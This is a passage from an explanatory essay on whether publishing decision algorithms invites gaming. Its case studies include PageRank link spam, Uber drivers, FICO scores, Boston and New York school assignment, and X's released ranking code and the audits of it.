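Brin and Page expected the cost of buying links to keep manipulation under control, but links were cheap. Spammers built "link farms", networks of worthless sites that linked to the spammers' customers, and wrote programs that posted links in the comments on other people's blogs. All four conditions for harmful gaming held. Links had been a good sign of quality mainly because people made them for their readers, and that changed once a link could bring in customers.

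Google kept counting links but became more selective about which ones. In 2005 it introduced a label, "nofollow", that blogs could attach to links in comments to stop Google from counting them. A 2012 update called Penguin lowered the rankings of sites with suspicious links. From 2016 Penguin mostly ignored such links instead, which made it harder to harm a competitor by creating spam links to its site.

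It's unclear how much of this spam was due to publication. Site owners could have noticed for themselves that pages with many links ranked well. Earlier search engines relied more on the words on a page, and people filled pages with popular search terms without needing to see a formula.

In March 2024 an automated program posted thousands of Google's internal documents on GitHub, a site for sharing code, according to Search Engine Land's *HUGE Google Search document leak reveals inner workings of ranking algorithm*. The documents described more than 14,000 attributes that Google might use in ranking. ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, compared the documents to a list of ingredients without the recipe, because they did not show how Google weighed the attributes. Google confirmed the leak to Search Engine Roundtable, a trade news site, but warned against drawing conclusions from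 information that was out of context, outdated or incomplete.

The leak was accidentally close to the partial disclosure that Cofone and Strandburg recommend, in which an operator lists the features but not how they combine. The marketing agency Workshop Digital wrote in *Google Search's API Documentation Leak* (2024) that the leak didn't necessarily change its daily work, much of which already aimed at these signals. It thought the documents revealed more about Google's honesty, since they contradicted some of the company's public statements. This is only one firm's impression, and a spammer who found something useful in the documents would have had good reason to keep quiet.

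### Uber drivers comparing notes

Uber doesn't publish its full rules for assigning trips and setting fares, but drivers try to work them out together. UNSW BusinessThink's *How Uber drivers revolt against algorithmic management* reports on McDaid's doctoral research on drivers. Some switched the app off and on at different times to confuse the algorithm. Drivers also exchanged strategies in Facebook groups and on Reddit.

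Drivers can earn more by going offline because Uber raises fares when there are too few drivers for the passengers. If 10 of the 30 drivers waiting at an airport switch off the app together, the system counts only 20, and the fare may rise for all 30 once the 10 return. The number of drivers online is a proxy for the number willing to work, and drivers can change it by switching off the app. Uber has said it has technical safeguards against this. It can also close a loophole without announcing it, so drivers find out only when a trick stops working and then have to look for another.

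Much of the evidence comes from what drivers tell researchers, which shows what they try more reliably than whether it works. A driver who restarts the app and then gets a long, well-paid trip may credit the restart when the trip was luck.

Drivers also phoned passengers for information that the app didn't provide. Here they were getting around secrecy rather than exploiting a known rule. Showing the destination removes one reason for such calls but also makes it easier for drivers to refuse short trips.

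### The published factors in a credit score

American credit scores show that people can know a good deal about a rule without making it useless. FICO, whose scores are the most widely used, publishes the five factors it uses and their approximate weights, but not the formula.

| Factor | Approximate weight |
|---|---|
| Payment history | 35% |
| Amounts owed | 30% |
| Length of credit history | 15% |
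| New credit | 10% |
| Mix of types of credit | 10% |

Payment history and the length of credit history, which normally take years to build, carry half of the weight. Amounts owed are easier to manipulate, because a borrower can pay down a card shortly before the bank reports the balance and run the debt up again afterwards.

In the 2000s, companies found a way to sell even the parts of a credit score that normally take years to build. For a fee, they had a customer added as an "authorised user" of a card belonging to a stranger with a long, clean record. The account then appeared in the customer's file, so the customer could gain ten years of good history within weeks. In 2007 FICO announced that its next score would ignore authorised users. It reversed this decision in 2008 because many married couples share accounts for ordinary reasons, and said it would try to reduce the abuse in other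 ways.

Lenders have kept using FICO scores for decades with the main factors public, so the scores must still be useful to them. Their continued use doesn't show whether the scores would predict better if the factors were secret. The case for publication also covers only the broad factors, because FICO has never disclosed the full formula.

### Boston's school places

Families in Boston used to rank up to five schools, and the city assigned places from their lists. Each school gave priority to pupils with a brother or sister there and, for half of its places, to pupils who lived nearby. A random number broke ties. The city filled the places in rounds, considering only first choices in the first round, only second choices in the second, and so on. Each assignment was final.

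Suppose three pupils, Ana, Ben and Cleo, are applying to three schools, Oak, Pine and Elm, which have one place each.

- Ana and Ben like Oak best, then Pine, then Elm. Cleo likes Pine best, then Oak, then Elm.
- Ben has the highest priority at Oak, followed by Ana and then Cleo.
- Ana has the highest priority at Pine, followed by Cleo and then Ben.

If everyone ranks the schools honestly, the old mechanism works as follows.

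1. Ana and Ben apply to Oak, and Ben gets the place. Cleo applies to Pine and gets the place there.
2. Ana applies to Pine, but it is already full.
3. Ana gets a place at Elm, her last choice.

Ana had priority over Cleo at Pine and would have got the place there if she had ranked Pine first instead of Oak.

In July 2005 Boston voted to replace this mechanism with deferred acceptance, in which every place is provisional until the end. Here is how it works with the same honest lists.

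1. Ana and Ben apply to Oak, which holds its place for Ben and rejects Ana. Cleo applies to Pine, which holds its place for her.
2. Ana applies to Pine. She has a higher priority than Cleo, so Pine now holds its place for Ana and rejects Cleo.
3. Cleo applies to Oak, which rejects her because Ben has a higher priority.
4. Cleo applies to Elm, which has room. No one is left without a place, so all the places become final.

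Ana can now put Oak first without losing her claim to Pine. Economists have proved that under deferred acceptance no pupil can do better by ranking schools dishonestly, whatever the others do. Changing a list is as easy as before, but it no longer helps, so the third condition for harmful gaming is not met. The proof assumes that the schools' priorities are fixed, so a family could still gain by giving a false address near a popular school.

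*Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) examined how families used the old system. The city's guide advised parents to "consider choosing less popular schools" to improve their chances. A parents' group warned its members not to waste their second choice on a popular school, because such schools filled up in the first round. Many families seem to have understood this. The Lyndon elementary school had 50 places; 151 families ranked it first, but only 45 ranked it second.

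The Timilty, a middle school with 263 places, was the first choice of 618 families, so the 536 who ranked it second had no chance of getting in. Of 15,135 pupils, 2,910 listed oversubscribed schools as their top two choices, and 782 of those 2,910 got no place at any school they had listed. At least 63 of the 782 would have got one of their choices if they had left the second school off their list.

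Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues could identify this mistake because it is a mistake whatever a family wants. They could not measure strategic behaviour in general, because the records look the same whether a family that got its stated first choice was honest or had given up on a better school.

The superintendent argued that a new mechanism "levels the playing field" for parents who don't strategise well. Boston did not try to solve the problem by hiding the rule. Hiding it might have made things worse, since well-connected parents could still have pooled their results and worked out the rule.

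Later research from a place that made the same change supports his argument. Akbarpour et al. (2022) found that under the old mechanism, pupils with an alternative outside the system were more likely to list popular schools, presumably because they had less to lose if rejected. The difference disappeared after the switch to deferred acceptance.

The reform also has drawbacks. Cleo gets her first choice under the old mechanism if everyone is honest, but her last choice under deferred acceptance. When Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues ran both mechanisms on the lists that families of elementary pupils had submitted, the old one gave 77.9% their stated first choice and deferred acceptance gave 73.7%. Calsamiglia, Fu and Güell estimated in *Structural Estimation of a Model of School Choices* that the switch would reduce average welfare in Barcelona by the equivalent of 1,020 euros. One possible reason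 is that the old mechanism let families who cared most about a school show it by taking a risk.

### New York's lottery numbers

New York City also uses deferred acceptance, and gives each applicant a random number to break ties. Changes to admissions in 2021 made this number the main factor at most schools, but the education department at first refused to tell families their numbers.

*Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability through Crowdsourcing* (Marian, 2023) reports that the department gave two reasons unrelated to gaming. It said that parents would not understand the long strings of digits and letters, and that the numbers revealed little because a pupil's chances depended on who else applied.

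Neither reason was convincing. The department sorts the numbers from left to right, with digits 0 to 9 before letters a to f, so a number that begins with 0 is in the best sixteenth. In Marian's simulations of a school with 600 applicants, a number beginning with 3a was usually between the 21st and 25th percentiles. After parents campaigned under the state's freedom of information law, the department released the numbers on request in 2021. From the next admissions season, it showed them to middle- and high-school applicants before the deadline.

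Families had a good reason to want their lottery numbers early. High-school applicants could list only 12 programmes, and in 2021 about 7% of them matched with none. *Making school choice lotteries transparent* (Huang and Zhang, 2025) illustrates the benefit with two pupils who both prefer school A to school B, when each school has one place and each pupil can list one school. If the numbers are secret, both pupils may list A, and one then gets no place. If the numbers are known, the pupil with the better number lists A and the other lists B. Before the draw, each pupil has a 50% chance of getting A in either case, but when the numbers are known, both get a place. Revealing the numbers also led to more matches in laboratory experiments.

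This is a strategic response to disclosure, but Cofone and Strandburg would not call it gaming, because they reserve that term for socially undesirable behaviour that brings people unwarranted benefits. How much it helped in New York is less certain. Among families who answered Marian's surveys, the share without a match fell from 22% in 2021 to 1.5% in 2023. But these families were volunteers, and fewer than 10% of them had low incomes, compared with about 72% of applicants.

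Disclosure created one opportunity for gaming. In 2022 a parent noticed that cancelling an application and starting again produced a new random number, according to a New York Post story quoted in *NYC plugs a school choice leak (of random numbers)* (2022), a blog post by the economist Alvin Roth. Someone who drew five numbers and kept the best would be, on average, about 17% of the way down the list, compared with 50% for a single draw. The department found that 163 of about 129,000 applicants had received new numbers, and restored their original ones.

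In a letter that Roth published in *More on NYC school choice lotteries* (2022), Marian suggested that the flaw arose because the system attached numbers to applications rather than to pupils. The flaw was harmless while the numbers were secret, because nobody could tell whether a new number was better than the old one. Disclosure made the flaw exploitable, but the department could fix it without hiding the numbers again.

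Since late 2025, however, the city has hidden the numbers of families applying for nursery and kindergarten places until after the deadline. *Alert! Update in Application Process for 3-K Prek and K* (Szarf, 2025) reports the enrolment office's explanation that this was to stop people from creating several accounts and comparing numbers. Here the city did cite gaming as its reason for secrecy, but it hid one fact for a few weeks rather than the whole system. Older applicants can still see their numbers as soon as they start an application, perhaps because most already have school records that make duplicates easier to spot.

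The delay probably does these families little harm, since they can list as many choices as they like. High-school applicants have also had no limit since 2024, but they still benefit from the numbers. New York City Public Schools' *Chances of an Offer* describes a tool that uses each applicant's number, priorities and other details to estimate their chances at each programme, so families no longer have to interpret the number themselves.

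The city has also published the code that draws the numbers. New York City Public Schools' *Random Numbers in Admissions* shows that the code takes no information about a child's race, income or address. Parents who can't see their child's number until after the deadline might still suspect that someone changed it in the meantime. The city could address this by giving each family a cryptographic commitment when they apply, which works like a sealed envelope that they can open after the deadline.

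## X's publication of its ranking code, 2023 to 2026

New York City risked little by publishing the code that draws its lottery numbers, because the draw uses no information about applicants and does not learn from them. The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published code for a nearly opposite system, its "For You" feed. The feed learns from what users do, combines many models and services, and determines which authors find readers, so authors have good reason to game it.

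X has released parts of its ranking code several times since March 2023 and has left out different things each time. The releases show how much outsiders can explain about a large, changing system from some of its parts. They also show how authors react when a company publishes its ranking formula, hides it and publishes it again.

### How the feed chooses posts

When a user opens the feed, the system collects a few thousand candidate posts. In the version X published in August 2026, a component called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. Two others, Phoenix and SimClusters, look for posts the user might like from accounts they don't follow. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

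Phoenix also predicts what the user would do with each remaining post. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and it bases its predictions on the user's recent actions and what it has learned about the user over time. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author read the code with the help of AI, Phoenix makes about sixty predictions per post. These include the chances that the user will like, reply to or report the post, and how many seconds the user will spend on it.

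The system multiplies each prediction by a fixed number, called a signal weight, and adds up the results. X sets these weights itself in a short configuration file, whereas training sets the parameters inside Phoenix. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news article, lists the main weights. The table applies some of them to a post with invented probabilities.

| Predicted action | Signal weight | Chance for this user | Effect on score |
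|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | +0.0500 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | +0.0500 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.1% | +0.0200 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | −0.0432 |
| Report | −234 | 0.005% | −0.0117 |
| **Total** | | | **0.0651** |

The system then multiplies the score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the author, which lowers it to 0.0488. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and later ones keep at least 25%. The system can also move one post from a little-known author up to around 15th or 16th place, to give new authors a chance. If the user and the author follow each other, an original post gets a reply weight of 20 instead of 5, which would more than triple the score in the table. Another step spreads out similar posts.

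The system selects 50 posts and shows about 35, because separate visibility rules can remove some. These rules are stricter for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. JOPR counts 26 checks that apply only to these posts. One of them uses a spam detector set to catch as much spam as possible, so it also catches innocent posts. An author can therefore keep getting likes from followers while new readers stop arriving.

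The steps after Phoenix are ordinary arithmetic and rules, and anyone with the code can follow them. The comparison between posts is also fairly simple, because Phoenix scores each post independently of the other candidates. Nobody outside X can say why Phoenix estimates a 1% chance that a particular user will reply to a post, because X hasn't published the trained model.

### What each release contained

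| Release | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Code for selecting posts and training models; signal weights, in a separate file | Trained models, user data, code for most safety classifiers |
| January 2026 | Rewritten code built around a transformer | Signal weights, trained model, training data |
| May 2026 | A version outsiders can run, with a small demonstration model | Signal weights, full trained model |
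| August 2026 | Signal weights, visibility filters, training code, a tool that shows users their labels | Full trained model, instructions given to the AI that labels posts, some safety cut-offs |

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, analysed the March 2023 release for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He argued that code reveals little about a system that learns its rules from data. He wrote that two models trained on the same data with different algorithms usually behave more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm. Twitter could not release the data or the trained models without violating users' privacy, so nobody outside the company could check why a particular tweet reached a particular person.

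In his view, the most useful disclosure was the ranking formula, which no major platform had published before. It was not in the code, because Twitter changed the weights too often to keep them there and had to publish them separately. This weakens the case for demanding code but supports transparency, since a company can publish a page of weights without releasing anything else.

Readers can misjudge a weight's effect even when the published value is correct. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four, but Narayanan pointed out that the effect on reach could be smaller or larger than that. A higher score puts a tweet in front of more users, and their reactions change later predictions, which affect who sees the tweet next. Only the company could measure the result, by comparing users with and without the boost.

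The published weights also changed almost at once. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* reports that Twitter replaced the first set, which its engineers said was left over from Jack Dorsey's time as chief executive. Accounts of the 2023 weights still disagree. CSMaP, a New York University centre that studies social media and politics, reported that a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, while a later audit of the code says 27 likes. Since a like counted half as much as a retweet, the first figure is double the second. Each may be correct for a different version of the file.

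In January 2026 X published a rewritten system in a new repository. X said it ranks everything with a transformer based on Grok, the language model made by its sister company xAI. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that this time X left out the signal weights "for security reasons". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that the release was "redacted" and gave a false impression that outsiders could use it to audit the company. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks at the University of Graz, had the algorithm's code but not the model needed to run it.

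Lazzaroni also said that the older system ranked posts by actual numbers of likes and replies, while the new one ranks them by Grok's predictions of what a user will do. That overstates the change, because the 2023 formula already multiplied predicted probabilities, though the model did take over more of the ranking. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that preferences once visible in the source code are now inside the trained model, where readers of the code can't find them.

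Elon Musk, who owns X, had promised to repeat the release every four weeks with notes on what had changed, according to PPC Land (2026). The next major release came sixteen weeks later. X (2026) said it included a pipeline that people could run from end to end, but the model supplied with it was a small demonstration version. Users could check that the parts fit together, but not what the real feed would show.

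The release of 13 August 2026 restored the signal weights, added the visibility filters and made the codebase 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X did not explain why weights that were a security risk in January were safe to publish seven months later. Either it had overestimated the risk or it had decided that the benefits outweighed it.

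X also began testing a tool called "Under the Hood", which lets some users download a file of the labels that may have limited their reach in the past month. The code lists every label X might apply, but an author needs a tool like this to see which ones X did apply. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes X's aim of letting people "answer for themselves" whether it limits their reach.

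The tool is a partial answer at best, since an author who finds a spam label still doesn't learn what triggered it. Begeek (2026) complains in *Les shadowbans de X deviennent plus visibles, sans vraiment devenir plus clairs* that the tool mostly provides aggregate statistics in a raw data file that few people will want to open. Washenko (2026) reports in *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility* that X added notices in September for posts it had restricted under local law.

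Several readers on Slashdot doubted that the published code was the code X runs. Outsiders can't settle this by reading the code, but they can test some of its rules. For example, JOPR found that the system keeps only the highest-scoring post from each conversation. If volunteers' feeds regularly contained two posts from the same conversation, the published code would be wrong or out of date. Passing the test would prove much less, since X could follow that rule and still change the weights. The sealed-envelope method that Kroll and colleagues proposed would help verify that X runs the code it published.

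### Tracing the code backwards

The most careful examination of X's code is *A Code-Level Audit of X*, which Bekavac and Mayer (2026) of the University of St. Gallen published in November. They audited the older repository as updated in September 2025, so their findings don't cover the system X began publishing in January 2026 or the weights it released in August.

The repository contains about 615,000 lines of code, too many to read from beginning to end, so Bekavac and Mayer started from the finished feed and worked backwards. They first set aside any code the live feed didn't use. For each decision, they asked which component had made it and where that component got its information, continuing until they found the source or reached something X hadn't published, which they called a dead-end. They then sorted the components into four classes.

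- Fully inspectable: the code and its settings are both public. An example is the rule in this version that removes posts more than 48 hours old.
- Parameter-dependent: the code is public, but X can change its settings elsewhere. The public code multiplies strangers' posts by 0.75, but the live system might use another number.
- Interface only: the code calls a model or service that X hasn't published. Grok's judgement that a post is spam arrives this way.
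- Opaque: the code contains only a name. It refers to a table of "evergreen" posts, which can get extra routes into people's feeds, but does not show who or what chooses them.

They found 13 dead ends. Three were public code with missing settings or data, six were models or services that the code calls but doesn't include, and four were little more than names. One of the first three involved the full set of 30 signal weights, which the public code sets to zero. With those values, every post would score zero and the system couldn't rank anything.

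All 13 exist because X withheld something, not because the auditors couldn't understand a component it had published. The audit is therefore strong evidence of secrecy, but little evidence about whether the system is too complex to explain. Bekavac and Mayer accept that trade secrets and security may justify some of the omissions, and note that outsiders can't judge which ones. If X had released its trained ranking model, the auditors would have faced the harder problem of interpreting it.

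X's treatment of paying subscribers shows how a learned model can replace a readable rule. In March 2023 the code multiplied the scores of a subscriber's posts by 4 for followers and by 2 for everyone else. By 2025 those multipliers were gone, but the ranking model still received the author's subscription status as an input, which might raise the score, lower it or have no effect. X could find out without interpreting the model's parameters, by scoring the same posts with the status switched on and off. Bekavac and Mayer list this test among the evidence a researcher should ask for.

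They also found that Grok could label posts as politically left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label doesn't affect recommendations, and nothing in the released ranking code uses it. But if X turns on a setting, the system can record how many posts of each kind it showed to each user. The code doesn't show whether X has turned the setting on or what X does with the records. An outsider can therefore confirm that one part of the system doesn't use the label without knowing whether another part does.

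Publishing unused code can also make an audit less accurate. The repository still contained parts of the 2023 system that the 2025 feed no longer used, and those parts contained 36 references to undefined settings. If Bekavac and Mayer had not checked for unused code, they would have reported these references as more missing information. They recommend that X mark which code is live.

Publishing Grok's model and instructions would not be enough to explain why a post had disappeared. Grok labels each post once, and X stores the label for later use, at least for a while. An auditor who ran the same model on the same post might get a different label, so the auditor would also need the stored one.

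Bekavac and Mayer had only the code, so they could not determine which optional features were switched on, how often any rule took effect, or how it changed what people saw. The public version was also often out of date. Musk said in 2023 that X would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but the old repository received only two substantial updates after its first release, in July 2023 and September 2025. If X kept to that pace, it produced between 400 and 800 versions in the 26 months between those two updates.

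### Changes since August

The new repository seems to follow the live system more closely. The evidence comes from one X user, ThePeterMick, who reads each release with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and summarised the latest changes in early December in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. No independent audit covers this period, so these details are less certain than those in the St. Gallen study.

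According to the thread, X changed the weight for "not interested" four times in under four months, taking it from −43.2 to −55.72. It increased the penalty by 10% in late September, another 10% in mid-October, about 1.5% in early November and 5% in early December.

According to the thread, "not interested" now counts more against an author. This is true relative to a report or a reply between people who follow each other, because those weights stayed the same. But the weight for a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708, so "not interested" went from 86.4 times the weight of a like in August to 78.7 times in December. Only the relative sizes of the weights affect the order of posts, so anyone who tracks a single weight can get the direction of a change wrong.

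Frequent change is a weak reason for not publishing signal weights, because anyone can save each version of such a short file, though it is a much better reason for not explaining Phoenix.

The thread also reports that on 19 November X added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. The labels were switched off at first, but by early December the system was looking them up for the top 200 candidates each time it built a feed. According to X's description of the reply label, predicted replies do not count towards the ranking of a post that carries it. However, the final switch that would make the ranking formula ignore those replies is not in the public code. X has built a penalty for reply-baiting, but outsiders can't confirm that it is in force. The thread considers this likely, because it would be wasteful to look up labels for 200 posts and not use them.

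Other rules changed within days. X automatically labels people who reply suspiciously fast to strangers' posts. In late November, X exempted replies to posts that mention the person by name. In early December, it also exempted people who answer a reply to their own post, although a week earlier one of its software tests had required that they not be exempt. A guide to the spam rules written in November could therefore have been wrong by December.

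### Did publication increase gaming?

Replies are a proxy for interest that is easy to game. A post that asks people to name their favourite film can attract hundreds of replies without being worth reading. In the earlier example, raising the chance of a reply from 1% to 2% would raise the score by 0.05, or about 77%. All four of Cofone and Strandburg's conditions for harmful gaming can hold here.

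Spammers could create the links that Google's PageRank counted, but X's formula uses Phoenix's predictions of how each reader will react. The weights show authors which reactions to aim for, but not how to get them. An author who knows that a reply has a weight of 5 still has to write something that Phoenix predicts the reader will answer.

Many people misunderstood the weights. On the day of the August release, Malk wrote in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm* that sharing a link was "worth 40x a like" and that a single report could destroy a post. Others divided the size of the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and concluded that one report cancelled out 468 likes. The next day, X added a note to the code explaining that the weights multiply probabilities, not counts, and that the average probability of a report is less than a thousandth of that of a like. On average,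 therefore, the chance of a report lowers a post's score by less than half as much as the chance of a like raises it.

The same mistake leads to poor advice about links. Doubling the chance that someone copies the link would add only 0.02 to the score in the example, less than half the gain from doubling the chance of a reply. An author can't tell from the weights how likely each action is or how easily they can change that, and the best strategy depends on both.

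According to X's note, a report affects the ranking only if the post reached the person through their home feed, so an organised group that opens a post from a shared link and reports it shouldn't have the same effect. JOPR cautions that such reports could still influence moderation or other systems outside the formula.

Advice on beating the algorithm is plentiful, but this is weak evidence that publishing weights causes gaming. *X Opens Algorithm* (Houghton, 2026) explained the August release to musicians and marketers, with guidance on video, replies and links. Engadget found similar threads in January, when X had withheld the weights. One, with more than 350,000 views, advised users to "raise the vibrations of X". Thickstun said nobody could draw such conclusions from what X had released.

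There is much less evidence that people changed how they post. X's new labels suggest that its staff consider reply-baiting a problem, and X introduced them three months after it published how much replies count. But reply-baiting was common long before that. Facebook announced penalties for "engagement bait" in 2017 without having published its ranking weights. To show that X's release increased reply-baiting, researchers would need to count such posts before and after 13 August, preferably on another network as well, in case the practice was growing everywhere.

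No published measurement shows whether disclosure made X's feed better or worse. Nobody outside the company seems to have compared how well the ranking predicted users' interests, or how much low-quality material reached them, before and after August. The comparison would be difficult, because every author could read the weights on the same day and X then kept changing them. The percentages from the Kenyan experiment can't be applied to X, because the stakes and rules were too different.

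X has made the question harder to answer by restricting access to data. CSMaP described the 2023 release as "transparency theater" partly because Twitter was cutting off the access that researchers had used to study the platform. A company that cites gaming as a reason for secrecy should be willing to let others measure gaming, but X published the formula while making it expensive or impossible for outsiders to see what happened after the release.

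Some of the information X still withholds, such as several cut-offs in its safety rules, is easier to defend keeping secret. A spammer who knew an exact cut-off could stay just below it, while an ordinary author would gain little from knowing it. Narayanan accepted in 2023 that disclosure might help people game the system, but argued that a platform could detect gaming and make its algorithm more resistant. Labels for reply-bait, if they work, are an example of this approach.

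### What studies of behaviour found

Researchers can also study the feed by observing what it shows people and how they react. Five days after the August release, a Stanford-led team published a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the study found that the algorithm mistakes outrage for interest and fills the feed accordingly. Bonk (2026), in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, reports that the effect was greater for Democrats.

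The researchers must have done their work before X released the August code, so its weights can't have been the source of their result, and no one could have derived the result from those weights anyway. A reply has a weight of 5 whether the user is delighted or furious, and a quotation has the same weight whether it praises a post or mocks it. This suggests how a feed could count anger as interest, but it doesn't show how often users reply in anger, whether "not interested" clicks make up for it, or why the effect would differ between parties.

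Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) describes an experiment with nearly 5,000 X users, which found that turning on the "For You" feed may shift people's political opinions towards more conservative views. The shift persisted after users returned to a chronological feed. Someone with all the code and parameters could predict which posts these users would see, but would still need an experiment to learn how the posts changed their opinions.

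Behavioural studies, by contrast, can show that the feed favours angry posts but not which component is responsible. The cause might be the weight on replies, the choice of candidates, or a pattern that Phoenix learned from users. Bekavac and Mayer therefore want researchers to combine audits with behavioural studies. Experimenters can use their audit to choose which mechanisms to test, and the results can show which of those mechanisms matter.

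X could make that much easier without releasing Phoenix. JOPR found that the system briefly stores up to 750 scored candidates for each user. X could also save the sixty or so predictions behind each score, up to about 45,000 numbers per user. With volunteers' consent, researchers could then reduce the weight on replies, recalculate the scores and see whether the angry posts moved down, without needing to know how Phoenix made its predictions. This would show them how X's weights affect the order of posts, but not how users would behave if X changed the weights permanently.

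## Interviews, court rulings and disclosure to selected audiences

X withheld its signal weights in January 2026, citing security but offering no evidence. Operators often refuse disclosure with brief claims like this, which outsiders can't check. Interviews with people who build such systems give a better idea of what they fear from disclosure, and a few courts have made operators defend their secrecy.

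### What public officials worry about

*Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support...* (Veale, Van Kleek and Binns, 2018) draws on interviews from late 2016 with 27 people who worked on machine learning projects for governments in five OECD countries, not including the United States. Most were civil servants or contractors, in fields such as tax, policing, justice and child protection. The researchers took notes instead of recording, partly because people speak less freely about sensitive work on tape.

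A contractor who was developing policing software for a large city said people in his sector feared that criminal gangs would send nine "guinea pigs" to apply for passports and get arrested, to find a tenth whose application revealed a reliable way through.

The contractor was describing something he feared might happen, and his story is an odd argument for secrecy because the gang in it never sees the rule. It learns from who gets arrested, which it could do even if the authorities hid the rule perfectly. If each new kind of application had a one in five chance of succeeding, a gang that tried ten kinds would have an 89% chance of finding at least one that worked. Random checks would be a better defence, because an application that succeeded once might not succeed again.

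One tax agency was willing to say which sectors and sizes of business it was modelling, but its head of analytics feared that the model would become less useful if its weights were public. This is close to the partial disclosure that Cofone and Strandburg recommended in 2019. However, Veale and colleagues note that several public bodies already publish information about their models' weights.

Another tax agency told its own auditors what a model was designed to find, such as businesses likely to go bankrupt within six months, but not which indicators it used, because it feared that they would follow the indicators instead of the model's results. This seems a reasonable precaution, given that officials in Colombia falsified poverty scores.

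Interviewees mostly described complexity as something to avoid. Staff at two tax agencies had the skills to build neural networks but often chose simpler models, because their colleagues were more willing to use a system whose logic they could follow. A contractor who scored gang members' risk of knife crime cut the number of variables from 18,000 to eight. He and the police had agreed on a target accuracy of about 75%, which he said helped them avoid sacrificing transparency for accuracy.

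In one city, police patrolled the places where a model predicted crime, and the crime moved elsewhere. The project's police lead said the probability of a correct prediction "just tanked" in the first four weeks of the trial. The team then re-evaluated the model every two or three weeks, adding data on where officers had gone and what they had done, and the predictions started to improve with the third update. The police lead couldn't tell whether criminals were adapting or the police had simply caught the easiest ones first. Criminals could have adapted by watching the patrols, without knowing anything about the model.

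The interviews covered 27 people who agreed to talk, so their answers can't show how common each worry is. The answers suggest that officials who refuse disclosure are often sincere, but they can still overestimate the risk.

### Reasons to doubt the operator

In their 2026 article, Cofone and Strandburg attribute operators' tendency to exaggerate to what economists call a principal-agent problem. This arises when one party acts for another, has its own interests, and can't be closely watched. The public is the principal and the operator is its agent. Private lenders are agents too, because laws such as those against discrimination give them duties to the public.

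When a lender designs its system, it may tolerate mistakes that mainly hurt other people. If it wrongly refuses a good borrower, it loses some interest, but the borrower may lose a business. If someone later asks how the system works, an honest answer could bring the lender lawsuits and bad publicity, while most of the benefit would go to others. The lender therefore has a reason to overstate the risk that people would game the system, even if it is not hiding anything scandalous.

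Cofone and Strandburg argue that the usual case for protecting trade secrets is often weak for systems that make decisions about people. That case is that nobody would pay to develop a good system if competitors could copy it for free. But a government that builds its own system has no competitors, and one that orders a custom system has already paid for its development.

Secrecy may also last longer for these systems than for ordinary products. A competitor can buy a new engine and take it apart, but a lender's decisions are scattered among thousands of applicants. Milli and colleagues showed that people can copy some models from their explanations, but a competitor would first need access to the model or many letters from applicants. Cofone and Strandburg suggest protecting developers in other ways, such as patents, or delaying disclosure until developers have had time to recover their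 investment.

### Error profiles

An outsider who can't see the system needs a way to tell whether a refusal to disclose it is honest or self-serving. Cofone and Strandburg propose starting with the system's error profile, which shows how often it makes each kind of mistake for each group of people. A single accuracy figure can obscure large differences between groups. A system that is 97% accurate for one group and 65% accurate for another is still 90% accurate overall if the first group makes up about 78% of the people it judges.

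Equal accuracy can still hide a difference between groups. Suppose a lender judges 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and 800 in each group would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers refused | 20 of 800 (2.5%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Bad borrowers accepted | 80 of 200 (40%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| All errors | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

The lender makes the same number of mistakes about each group, but its mistakes mostly help Group A and hurt Group B. A good borrower from Group B is four times as likely to be refused as one from Group A. The COMPAS reoffending score had a similar pattern. Its overall error rates for black and white defendants were close, but it more often wrongly predicted that black defendants would reoffend.

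Cofone and Strandburg would require operators to publish these figures for any important decision, since the figures reveal nothing a cheat or competitor could use. If the figures differed greatly between groups, the operator would have to disclose more, either to the public or to an oversight body, unless it could justify the difference.

The operator should get a real chance to explain a difference between groups, because one can arise without neglect or prejudice. Suppose a lender uses a score that is equally reliable for two groups. In both, 90% of applicants in the strong band repay and 40% of those in the weak band do, and the lender accepts only the strong band. If 80% of Group A but only 50% of Group B are in the strong band, the lender refuses 10% of the Group A applicants who would have repaid and 31% of those in Group B. This gap appears because fewer people in Group B repay. The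 public may still object to it, but it doesn't prove that the lender did poor work.

Cofone and Strandburg also use error profiles to judge claims about gaming. A lender that already accepts many bad borrowers can't easily argue that it must keep its rule secret to avoid accepting them. They think very accurate systems are rarely easy to game and very inaccurate ones aren't worth protecting, so the claim is most plausible for systems in between. The history of PageRank casts doubt on their view of accurate systems. Links were a good sign of quality until people had a reason to fake them, so low error rates before publication don't guarantee low rates afterward. Cofone and Strandburg accept that such exceptions exist but expect them to be rare.

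### Measuring errors when the model keeps changing

Error profiles measure a system's final decisions, so they suit modular systems well. People can count a mistake without working out whether the fraud filter or the credit model caused it.

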